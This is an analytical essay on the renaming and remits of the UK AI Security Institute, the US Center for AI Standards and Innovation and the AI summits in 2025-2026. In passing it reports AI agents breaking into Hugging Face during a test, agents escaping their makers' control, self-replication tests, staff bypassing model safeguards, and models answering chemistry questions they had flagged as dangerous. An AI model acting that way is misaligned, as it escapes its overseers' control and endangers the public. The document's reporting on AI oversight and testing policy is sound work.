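- **Simplified AI research**, because a system that is good at AI research could greatly speed up the development of its successors.
- **Simplified self-replication**, in which a model tries to copy itself onto other computers without help.

Some of these abilities were improving, although a model that can copy itself in a simplified test may still be unable to do so against real defences, and may have no tendency to try. Nobody would need such tests to find out whether a model can help a fraudster, so the tests are strong evidence against Rachovitsa's view that the British institute now addresses only security risks, at least if "security" means defence against attackers.

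The institute also kept testing developers' safeguards, the third of its original areas. Its staff bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested, but the effort required had risen sharply in some cases. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to break one model's safeguards as those of another model released six months earlier.

This evidence shows that work on these subjects continued, but not how much staff time each received. The institute also chooses what its reports include. Still, it would have been unwise to publicize its work on loss of control if its minister had wanted that work abandoned. Instead, in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, presented the results as a sign of how seriously Britain took the responsible development of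 AI.

### Money and standing

The institute's resources appear to have grown. Its original £100 million, spread evenly from 2023 to 2030, would have been roughly £14 million a year. In November 2026, WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* also reported that the institute's budget was about eight times the American centre's, which implies around $80 million a year, several times the earlier average. The two figures may not count the same things, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the accounting would have to differ greatly for the budget to have actually shrunk.

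According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the autumn Budget provided £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences that use AI, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. This added to £200 million from the previous spending review. The release did not give the institute's share, and much of the money may go to ordinary cybersecurity.

The institute had also moved closer to the centre of government. By December 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he broke up the institute's parent department. This could have left the institute without a sponsor or influence, but it moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government, and Burnham gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. In September Burnham told MPs that this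 had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI within government, LBC reported in *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

### The bill that never arrived

A statutory right to test models would have changed the institute's position more than any new name. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election, which it won, had promised one element of such a law, "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".

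The Guardian reported that ministers had intended to publish a short bill before Christmas 2024. It would have required companies to hand over large models for testing by the institute, making a voluntary practice a legal duty. The newspaper mentioned no power to block a release, so the bill would not have created a licensing system.

In December 2024, a month after Trump's election, Kyle's comments to a parliamentary committee suggested that the bill was well advanced. By February the science minister, Patrick Vallance, was telling MPs that "there is no bill at the moment". Three Labour sources now expected no bill before the summer. One said officials had prepared a version months earlier, but Trump had put it in doubt and ministers were reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. A government spokesperson replied that ministers were still committed to legislation and would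 hold a public consultation.

This is better evidence of motive than anything in Kyle's public explanation of the name. The sources belonged to the governing party, and their account embarrassed it by suggesting that it had put a foreign president's preferences ahead of a manifesto promise. But they may have had their own aims. Someone who wanted the bill, for example, might have blamed Trump to shame ministers into publishing it. All three had also heard about the same plans, so their accounts may not be independent.

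The sources also gave two separate reasons why a government might drop a bill. It might want to avoid a quarrel with Washington, or it might fear that companies will invest elsewhere. Britain could have had the second worry under any American president, but Trump's victory made it more pressing because his administration was promising companies lighter rules in the United States. Both reasons fit the economic and foreign-policy explanation without assuming a British campaign against AI safety, which the sources did not describe.

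The bill still had not appeared by December 2025. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a LabourList article by a Labour supporter of regulation, blamed the delay on "competing priorities". This was a gentler explanation, and it suited an author who hoped to persuade the same ministers. The article called for a law against the pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, and proposed the institute as the regulator to enforce it. Such a law would have gone far beyond the bill that ministers had shelved.

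### Testing by permission

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, which had no legal power to require access. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with the company, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release a week earlier. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also cited reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete.

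In a letter published that month, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. If so, the company had not singled out the British testers. In October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He acknowledged the weakness of the arrangement, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

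By then the argument over legal powers had revived. On 4 September Onwurah wrote to Narayan about OpenAI's agents, during a test, breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the letter, which the UK Parliament published, she asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

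The case for a legal duty is that developers are most likely to refuse access when the results could hurt them. Araujo and colleagues thought the threat of stricter enforcement encouraged companies to cooperate, but that threat becomes less credible each year that a promised bill fails to appear. Stuart Harvey, a software executive quoted in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, suggested that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of doing business there.

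But legal powers might undermine what makes the institute useful. Its staff learn a good deal from informal cooperation with companies, and a company facing penalties may send lawyers to meetings and hand over only what the statute requires. The institute would also find it harder to advise developers on safeguards if it might later punish them for weaknesses in those safeguards.

British law would also have limited reach. Harvey's condition would work on a company that wanted to sell its model in Britain. It would have much less effect on a developer that had not yet offered its model abroad, especially if the American government wanted the model kept in the United States. The shelved bill would have given the institute more leverage in ordinary pre-release testing, but it might not have secured access to Mythos 5.1.

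### The directors' letter

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the speed of AI development. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, and it appeared the next day, while he was answering questions from the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. Their central judgement in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but they said they "remain highly uncertain" about this.

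The directors' main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Companies were already using AI to help build their next models, and the directors thought the fully automated version had "come a lot closer in recent months". If each model speeds up work on the next, there is less time to test each one. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

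Some of the institute's evidence came from cybersecurity, where it had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still, according to ITPro. Task length grows nearly threefold a year at the first rate and more than fivefold at the second. These figures concern one kind of work under test conditions, so they are much stronger evidence for the directors' worry about pace than for any particular forecast about loss of control.

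Burnham responded by giving the institute more to do. It would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, offer its expertise to other countries, and support companies with independent evaluations of their models. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek an agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He asked companies to be transparent, much as his predecessors had, but the measures 10 Downing Street announced did not include a law requiring developers to submit their models.

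The letter was one reason for his new interest. Another was a cyberattack that had disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. He told MPs that the attackers appeared to have used AI. Tom Ough, one of the commentators in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get the Prime Minister "truly exercised". This looks like learning, because new evidence about the risks led a government to widen an institution's role. It is also what the institute's founders had hoped for in 2023, when they described its evaluations as a possible early warning system.

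### Name, remit, powers and cause

The institute's remit changed only at the edges. It dropped bias and discrimination, added fraud and child sexual abuse, and kept loss of control, which by late 2026 was the subject of its most prominent warning. The change was a real retreat for people who worry mainly about discriminatory systems, but closer to a reframing for those who worry mainly about catastrophe.

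The institute lost no existing powers, only the prospect of a legal right to test models, and it lost that because the government shelved the bill, not because it renamed the institute. The government made the two decisions at about the same time, but could have made either without the other. Shelving the bill was the more important decision.

There is some evidence that the government renamed the institute to make it look harmless to Washington. Within weeks of Trump's inauguration, Kyle chose a security conference for the announcement, said he had no interest in policing speech, and praised American companies. His government was also delaying a bill for reasons that its own sources connected with Trump. These clues overlap, though, because a general wish for good relations with the United States could explain all of them without having prompted the new name.

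Domestic reasons probably contributed too. The criminal misuse team fitted a campaign against AI-generated child abuse images the government had begun earlier that month, and the growth plan gave ministers a reason to reassure businesses. The change was also partly a clarification, since weapons and hacking had always been prominent in the institute's work, but that doesn't explain why Kyle described dropping bias as if nothing had been removed.

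The least likely explanation is that Kyle was hostile to the institute and set out to cripple it. He defended its work on risks from the models themselves, and its budget and access to ministers later grew. Some of that growth came under another prime minister and after alarming incidents, so it is imperfect evidence of what Kyle intended. The institute's continued research on loss of control during 2025 is better evidence, because it came before both the change of prime minister and the incidents.

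The change therefore looks most like strategic accommodation by the institute's sponsor. Ministers probably wanted to accommodate the American government, not the organised opponents of AI regulation. Those opponents may have mattered indirectly, through their influence on Trump's administration, but none of Kyle's public explanations mentioned an investor, a campaign or a donor, and Britain had no equivalent of Leading the Future. A wish to stay aligned with Washington and attractive to AI companies is the best-supported explanation for the government's handling of the bill. That wish is only somewhat more likely to explain the new name than a domestic decision that happened to suit Washington.

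The test described earlier was whether old language returns once pressure weakens. Burnham's turn towards safety in 2026 does not settle this, because Trump was still in office and still dismissing international guardrails when Burnham called for them. Burnham revived the word "safety" in his own speeches but did not change the institute's name.

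## The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On 3 June 2025, less than four months after Britain renamed its institute, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick presented the change as a break with the Biden years, whereas Kyle had said the new British name better described work that would go on as before. Even so, the American testers kept working on most of the same subjects, and in 2026 the Trump administration set up a new federal scheme for testing advanced models. It put the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying and code-breaking agency, in charge and gave the centre only a marginal role.

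### An institute without its founding order

President Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI on 30 October 2023, and his administration announced the AI Safety Institute within days. In 2024 NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, added a consortium of companies, universities and others to advise on measuring AI safety. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the consortium grew from about 200 members to about 280, but NIST published so little about it that outsiders could not tell what it did.

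The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that she wanted to reduce the risks of AI models and label synthetic content so that people could recognize it. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* later described these aims and the institute's talks with allied governments about equal conditions for companies everywhere. OpenAI and Anthropic had also agreed to work with the institute on evaluating their main models.

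National security was prominent in this work before Trump returned to office. On 20 November 2024 the institute announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS, which it would chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* named the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health as members. They would test models for nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and conventional military uses. The taskforce was probably not a response to Trump's election win fifteen days earlier, because so many agencies are unlikely to have agreed on it in two weeks, and NIST traced the idea to a recent memorandum on AI and national security from Biden's White House.

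The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, on the grounds that it held back innovation and imposed "radical left-wing ideas". Trump repealed it on his first day in office. The institute continued to operate under its old name for more than four months after the repeal. In February 2025 it announced a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models.

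However, no statute protected the institute, so Lutnick could rename it and rewrite its instructions without asking Congress. In June 2026 the House science committee was still working on a bill to put its successor into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Lutnick's six instructions

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) opened with the words "Under the direction of President Trump". Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This is an odd description of the institute, which regulated nobody and worked with companies that chose to take part. The complaint makes more sense as a criticism of Biden's AI policy in general,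 or as a message to businesses that had disliked it.

He then gave the centre six tasks:

- to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards;
- to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security;
- to assess American and rival countries' AI systems, the spread of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
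- to look for security holes and foreign influence in rivals' systems, including backdoors, which let an outsider secretly control or enter a system;
- to develop and run tests with the military, the intelligence agencies and other departments;
- to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and secure American dominance of international standards.

The institute already worked on guidance, voluntary agreements and joint testing. It also tested whether AI could help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, which Lutnick named as examples of what the centre should focus on. He left out the other work in Kelly's account, on synthetic content and on cooperation with allies for its own sake. Gina Raimondo, his predecessor, had spoken of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI innovation" when she launched TRAINS, and of those aims Lutnick kept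 security and innovation.

Lutnick did not mention loss of control either, and his phrase "demonstrable risks" could have excluded it. In mid-2025 the case for worrying about it rested mainly on argument and laboratory tests, so a sceptical official could have called it speculative. But Lutnick introduced his examples with "such as", so the list was open, and a risk can become demonstrable. After AI agents escaped their makers' control in 2026, the centre helped to write the October guidance on agents that act against their operators' safeguards, and it did not need new instructions to do so.

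The additions depart further from the old institute's work than the omissions do. The old institute had examined what a model could do, regardless of who used it. Lutnick also wanted to know whose model it was, who was adopting it and whether the United States was ahead. This gives the centre a purpose that appeals to officials who care little about catastrophic risk, which may have helped it survive.

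The duty to oppose foreign regulation is harder to reconcile with testing. National standards agencies ordinarily promote their country's standards abroad, but arguing against other governments' laws is advocacy, and it gives the centre a stake in its own test results. If its testers find that an American model is dangerous, they weaken the case their colleagues are supposed to make abroad. A defender could reply that credible tests are the best argument against clumsy regulation, since a government that trusts American results has less reason to demand its own tests. That argument holds only if the centre publishes unfavourable results about American companies as well as favourable ones.

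Paulo Carvao of Harvard's Kennedy School took the renaming as proof that national policy had moved from a vision of "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to one that put innovation, speed and competitiveness first (Carvao 2025). He was right about Lutnick's stated priorities, but in July 2025 nobody could yet know which tests the centre would stop running.

### The tests after June 2025

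The centre kept testing models. By May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies. That month the centre signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to fit Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

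Under these agreements, developers often hand over models with their safeguards weakened or removed. A normal model may refuse to help design a weapon, which shows that the refusal works but not whether the model has the knowledge. Removing the safeguards lets testers check for the knowledge itself. It also requires considerable trust, because the company is giving the government a more dangerous product than it would sell. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which goes beyond the unclassified tests that Lutnick had told the centre to lead.

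NIST said that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. This is the centre's own count, and it combines pre-deployment tests with tests after release and other research. It therefore does not show how often the centre examined a model early enough for its developer to act on the results.

The centre's clearest new line of work was evaluating Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Both are "open-weight" models, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the centre needed no agreement with their makers. It had also published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, a kind of societal harm that the Trump administration was happy for a safety body to measure.

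Much of the centre's other work resembled what the institute was doing in 2024. In mid-2026 the centre carried out a joint exercise with Britain's AI Security Institute, according to NIST. It also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI systems before agencies adopt them. That agreement supports adoption as well as caution, because an agency is more likely to buy a system that somebody has tested.

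The agreement with Scale continued after the institute that announced it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In October 2026 the partners produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 advanced models on it. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. More worryingly, models usually answered questions even when they had identified them as potentially dangerous, and whether they answered did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit.

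FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quoted Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, as saying that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject. Scale would like to sell more such tests, so its praise for the partnership is weak evidence of the partnership's value. But the choice of subject is direct evidence that the centre still worked on misuse of chemistry sixteen months after dropping "safety" from its name.

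The consortium kept "safety" in its name after the institute dropped it, until NIST removed the word in late May 2026. NIST said that the group would now concentrate on innovation and adoption, and that the Action Plan had recommended the change. The new task groups did not fit this description well. One covered chemical and biological security, another "risks and impacts", and a third the bias and limitations of generative AI. Kyle had expressly told the British institute not to work on bias, but the American consortium kept the subject under a government much more hostile to it.

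By October it also had a group on monitoring and containing AI agents, numbered Task Group 8, although NIST had announced only six groups in May. The group's members commented on the October guidance, which ExecutiveGov described as ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Under these practices, developers would watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work, and notify the government. NIST said the guidance carried out another recommendation of the Action Plan, to make AI incidents part of ordinary emergency planning.

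### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He started on a Monday and was out by Thursday. The department said that it had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). But anonymous sources told The Washington Post that the White House had pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which had been fighting bitterly with the administration (reported in Slashdot, 2026, *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days*).

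His replacement, Chris Fall, who had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told reporters that the post had always been temporary, which may be true, though officials have an obvious reason to say so when a director leaves so soon. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department expected to name a successor within weeks, but Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

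Burns's removal was probably the more damaging episode for the centre. It competes for staff with companies that pay far more, and most of the people who best understand the most advanced models have worked at those companies. If having worked at a company that is out of favour disqualifies a candidate, the centre will have very few qualified people to choose from.

Funding did not make up for this, because the centre's allocation had stayed at $10 million a year while prices and the number of models to test had risen. ABC News reported further departures but gave no new headcount. Members of the president's own party were trying to strengthen the centre while it was losing its directors. The House committee's bill, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte, would have given the centre a legal basis and authorised funding.

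The centre then stopped publishing findings about particular companies' models. Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why. He was concerned mainly about the findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026). ABC News later said that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is slightly too strong, given the October guidance and DualChem, but neither contains the government's findings about a particular company's model. In late November the centre's website still featured its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from June, as news.

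A testing body that cannot block a release can influence others only by telling the developer privately, warning the rest of the government or informing the public. Without published reports, only the first two remain, and outsiders cannot check whether anyone listened. The lack of published reports is therefore a more serious retreat than the change of name.

The reason is unclear, but it could be a staff shortage, a move to classified work or an instruction to stay quiet. ABC News, citing two former officials, also reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials would alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre attention and money. Moving to the Cabinet Office brought Britain's institute similarly close to the prime minister,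 but that move was made openly, and the prime minister then asked the institute to publish its warning.

### The June order

On 2 June 2026, a year after Lutnick's announcement, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Its preamble credits him with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" of the previous administration. It also sets up a federal scheme for examining advanced models that is more ambitious than the centre's voluntary agreements. The order has two main parts.

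The larger part concerns cyber defence. Trump told agencies to protect military and civilian networks, and gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearing house where government and industry would find and fix software weaknesses. He also wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to have better tools, including access to the most capable models where appropriate.

The testing scheme, which the agencies had 60 days to design, would work as follows:

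1. The NSA, the Treasury and the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, develop a classified set of tests for how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The head of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and which models qualify.
3. A developer that chooses to take part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
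4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who can use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure before it becomes widely available.

The 30 days are counted back from the planned release to trusted partners, not the public release, so the government could have a model for more than a month before the public did. Trump also ruled out interpreting the order as authorizing any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause was a response to people who wanted mandatory approval of new models, and it leaves developers free to ignore the scheme.

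An earlier draft had asked for 90 days' access. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the shorter period as a concession to business, and EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that companies had argued the longer one would delay their products. The rest of the text seems to have been fairly settled, since Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. Shortening the access period while keeping the rest of the scheme fits commercial lobbying much better than pressure from opponents who wanted no testing at all.

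The White House said on 3 August that the scheme was ready. An official claimed that the agencies had met their deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). However, the agencies had not released the document, the measures they would use, or the date on which companies would start (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

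An agency has good reason to keep its test questions secret, because developers who know them can train their models to do well on them or to hide their capabilities. Fenkell made a similar point about DualChem, whose questions Scale keeps private so that models cannot learn them. But an agency can keep its questions secret and still publish the rules it uses to judge the answers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) made roughly that complaint. Under the order, the NSA both sets the threshold and decides who has crossed it, and nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The federation proposed that government-funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers, should check the standards. It also wanted NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners,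 because early access to a powerful model is valuable and the government could otherwise give it to favourites. This would take more time and add another layer of review, which companies that objected to 90 days would probably resist.

Trump's order did not mention CAISI. It required the agencies in charge only to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST. Giving the NSA the lead was reasonable, because testing models' hacking abilities requires its expertise. But the centre already had agreements with the main developers, had tested unreleased models, and chaired TRAINS, to which the NSA belonged. An administration that saw the centre as its main testing body would probably have given it a larger role.

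### The September accord and a third name

In September 2026, after companies had reported that AI agents were escaping their control, Trump invited nearly two dozen technology leaders to lunch. On September 29, several of their companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal and external reviews of their work. By November, his administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies complied.

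That evening Trump signed the order on vocabulary. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports this signing together with that of the accord, which is a separate document about what companies do. The order only changes what officials call the technology. It requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, reports and websites, though not in laws, existing regulations or contracts. By the next day, NIST had retitled its long-standing web page on artificial intelligence *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017).

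Trump's order defines the new term, "super intelligence", as everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, including programs that recommend films. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI more capable than people, which many of them fear. Officials who want to warn about such AI now need a different term.

Trump's reason for the renaming was that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* interpreted the change as an attempt to improve the image of an unpopular technology, and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. If that was the aim, this renaming responded to public hostility to AI, unlike the 2025 renaming, which responded to hostility to regulation.

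The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its remit barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists Lutnick's six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The change was almost entirely one of framing. In the months before it, by contrast, the centre had lost two directors and largely stopped speaking publicly under the same name.

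On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He also named the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office as members, but nobody from NIST. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the members would answer to Trump and his chief of staff. The group is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, which overlaps with the centre's role as industry's "primary point of contact".

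Clayton regards AI as a national security issue, but he had rejected a pause in its development the month before, arguing that other countries would continue. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* reported that it was unclear what his appointment would mean for the industry.

| Arrangement in late 2026 | Who runs it | What it covers | What the public learns |
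|---|---|---|---|
| The centre's agreements and tests | CAISSI, part of NIST | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models | Guidance, but few or no reports on particular models since the summer |
| Testing scheme under Executive Order 14409 | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | Models' ability to carry out cyberattacks | Little; the tests are classified |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | Internal and external reviews | No published method of checking compliance |
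| Super Intelligence Force | Clayton, reporting to Trump and his chief of staff | Coordination and outreach | No testing role announced |

Developers take part voluntarily, so opponents of regulation had little to object to, which helps explain how federal testing could grow under Trump. Testing also serves people who see AI mainly as a contest with China, because they want to know what the newest models can do before anyone else does. Trump wrote in the June order that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". His administration probably took note of how quickly models' hacking skills were improving and responded in the only way its supporters would tolerate.

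### Who decided, and why

Lutnick imposed the renaming in June 2025 and credited the president. A week later, NIST (2025) credited him in the same words when it explained the change to its advisory committee. The change of government explains the renaming well, since the Republican platform had condemned Biden's AI policy before the election and Trump had already revoked the order behind it.

There is no known sign that the institute itself sought a compromise, such as its staff offering to give up the word "safety" in order to keep their tests. NIST had only an acting director at the time, who was in a poor position to bargain with a cabinet secretary. The institute may still have had supporters. Scale wanted its partnership to survive, and the new role as industry's point of contact suited companies that preferred to deal with one office rather than many. But Fenkell, who had good reason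 to publicize Scale's influence, claimed no part in writing the remit. Most of the other signs of support came too late to have shaped the remit. Obernolte's bill, OpenAI's request for more funding and the decision to hire Burns all date from 2026.

Another possibility is that Lutnick was protecting the institute. He could have closed it, but he kept it inside NIST, preserved its most important tests and gave it a purpose that Trump's allies could support. His harsh words about the past are compatible with this, though the later evidence is mixed. The agreements with developers and the growth of TRAINS suggest that the department wanted the testing to continue. So does the choice of Burns, since someone at Commerce evidently thought a researcher from a safety-minded company was the right person to lead the centre. But any protection Lutnick gave was limited. The budget stayed flat, the White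 House apparently overruled the appointment within days, and the centre had a permanent head for only three months of the rest of the year.

The organised opposition could have influenced these changes from inside the government. David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, was Trump's AI adviser when Lutnick made his announcement, and investors had been among the loudest critics of safety rules. Neither Lutnick nor NIST mentioned Sacks, and his position shows only that he had the opportunity. He is also hard to cast simply as an opponent of AI safety, because by September 2026 he had backed warnings about the technology from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and supported the idea of slowing down, provided companies did so without asking for anyone's permission.

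A Republican administration would probably have dropped Biden's vocabulary because it was his, even if no investor had written a manifesto. The opposition more plausibly influenced what replaced it, since partisanship alone does not explain why the new name includes "innovation" or why a small team of testers has to argue against other countries' AI laws.

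## The summits and the network of institutes drop the word safety

Governments began dropping the word "safety" from the names of their joint meetings on AI before either Britain or the United States renamed its institute. The Bletchley meeting of November 2023 was called the AI Safety Summit. The AI Seoul Summit followed in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. The international network of safety institutes removed the word from its name in December 2025.

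The summits have no permanent staff, and each host government chooses the title and agenda of its own meeting. A new title is therefore evidence of the host's priorities, while the declarations are better evidence of what the other governments were willing to support.

### Seoul loses the word but keeps the subject

Britain co-hosted the Seoul meeting with South Korea and presented it as building on Bletchley's legacy, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), but the title no longer included the word "safety". The Institute for the Future of Work's *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* recorded that many panelists at the AI Fringe, a programme of public events around the summits, welcomed the change. They wanted to discuss known harms as well as existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Their complaint that the safety agenda was too narrow was almost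 the opposite of the accelerationists' complaint.

The leaders of ten countries and the European Union declared at Seoul that safety, innovation and inclusivity were "interrelated goals", which made safety one of three subjects instead of the only one. But ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed on a statement about severe risks that was far more specific than anything in the Paris or Delhi texts. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' (2024) collection of the summit's documents, includes two such risks. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission.

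The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless somebody reduced them, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria joined this statement, so poorer countries were also willing to discuss loss of control.

### France had its title by May 2024

The *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which the UK government published on 21 May, ends with a reference to the "upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France". President Biden's government was among those that agreed to the declaration, five and a half months before Trump won the American election. Neither Trump's victory nor anything his officials said in Paris the following February can therefore explain the French summit's title.

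On the day of the declaration, President Emmanuel Macron announced new investment in AI at the Elysée Palace. *Macron announces new investments in tech* (Davies, 2024) quotes him telling an audience of technology leaders and politicians that "the city of lights will become the city of artificial intelligence". According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), his summit envoy, Anne Bouverot, told a committee of French MPs a few days before the Paris meeting that France had a clear economic objective of putting itself and Europe on the world map of AI. She also wanted to make the subject more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education.

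Bouverot may have emphasised national advantage because it would appeal to French MPs. But Macron's speech supports her account, and he gave it long before anyone in Paris needed to please a Trump administration. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interpreted "action" as the adoption of AI, and Macron's aim as conveying optimism instead of risk management.

The French agenda also seems to have taken shape before the American election. France described it to other EU governments three weeks after the vote, in a note dated 26 November 2024 and circulated as the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024). But the note shows that working groups had been preparing proposals since June on the same five topics: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. France also promised attention to the needs of the Global South. The risks it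 listed included misinformation, discrimination, malicious use and a widening digital divide, but not loss of control.

### Vance in Paris

In the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), governments agreed that AI's benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They praised the work at Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They did not mention weapons, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to have ready by the summit. Officials may have continued that work elsewhere, but for the governments that had signed at Seoul, including the co-chairs France and India, the statement was a retreat in substance.

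The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries that signed the summit's statement. The first official list has 58 country entries, but Estonia appears twice. The list includes China but not the United States or Britain. Reuters reported that Washington gave no immediate reason, while a spokesperson for the British prime minister said Britain would only join initiatives "in the UK's national interest". The statement contained no new promises on catastrophic risk, so neither government can have been refusing to make them.

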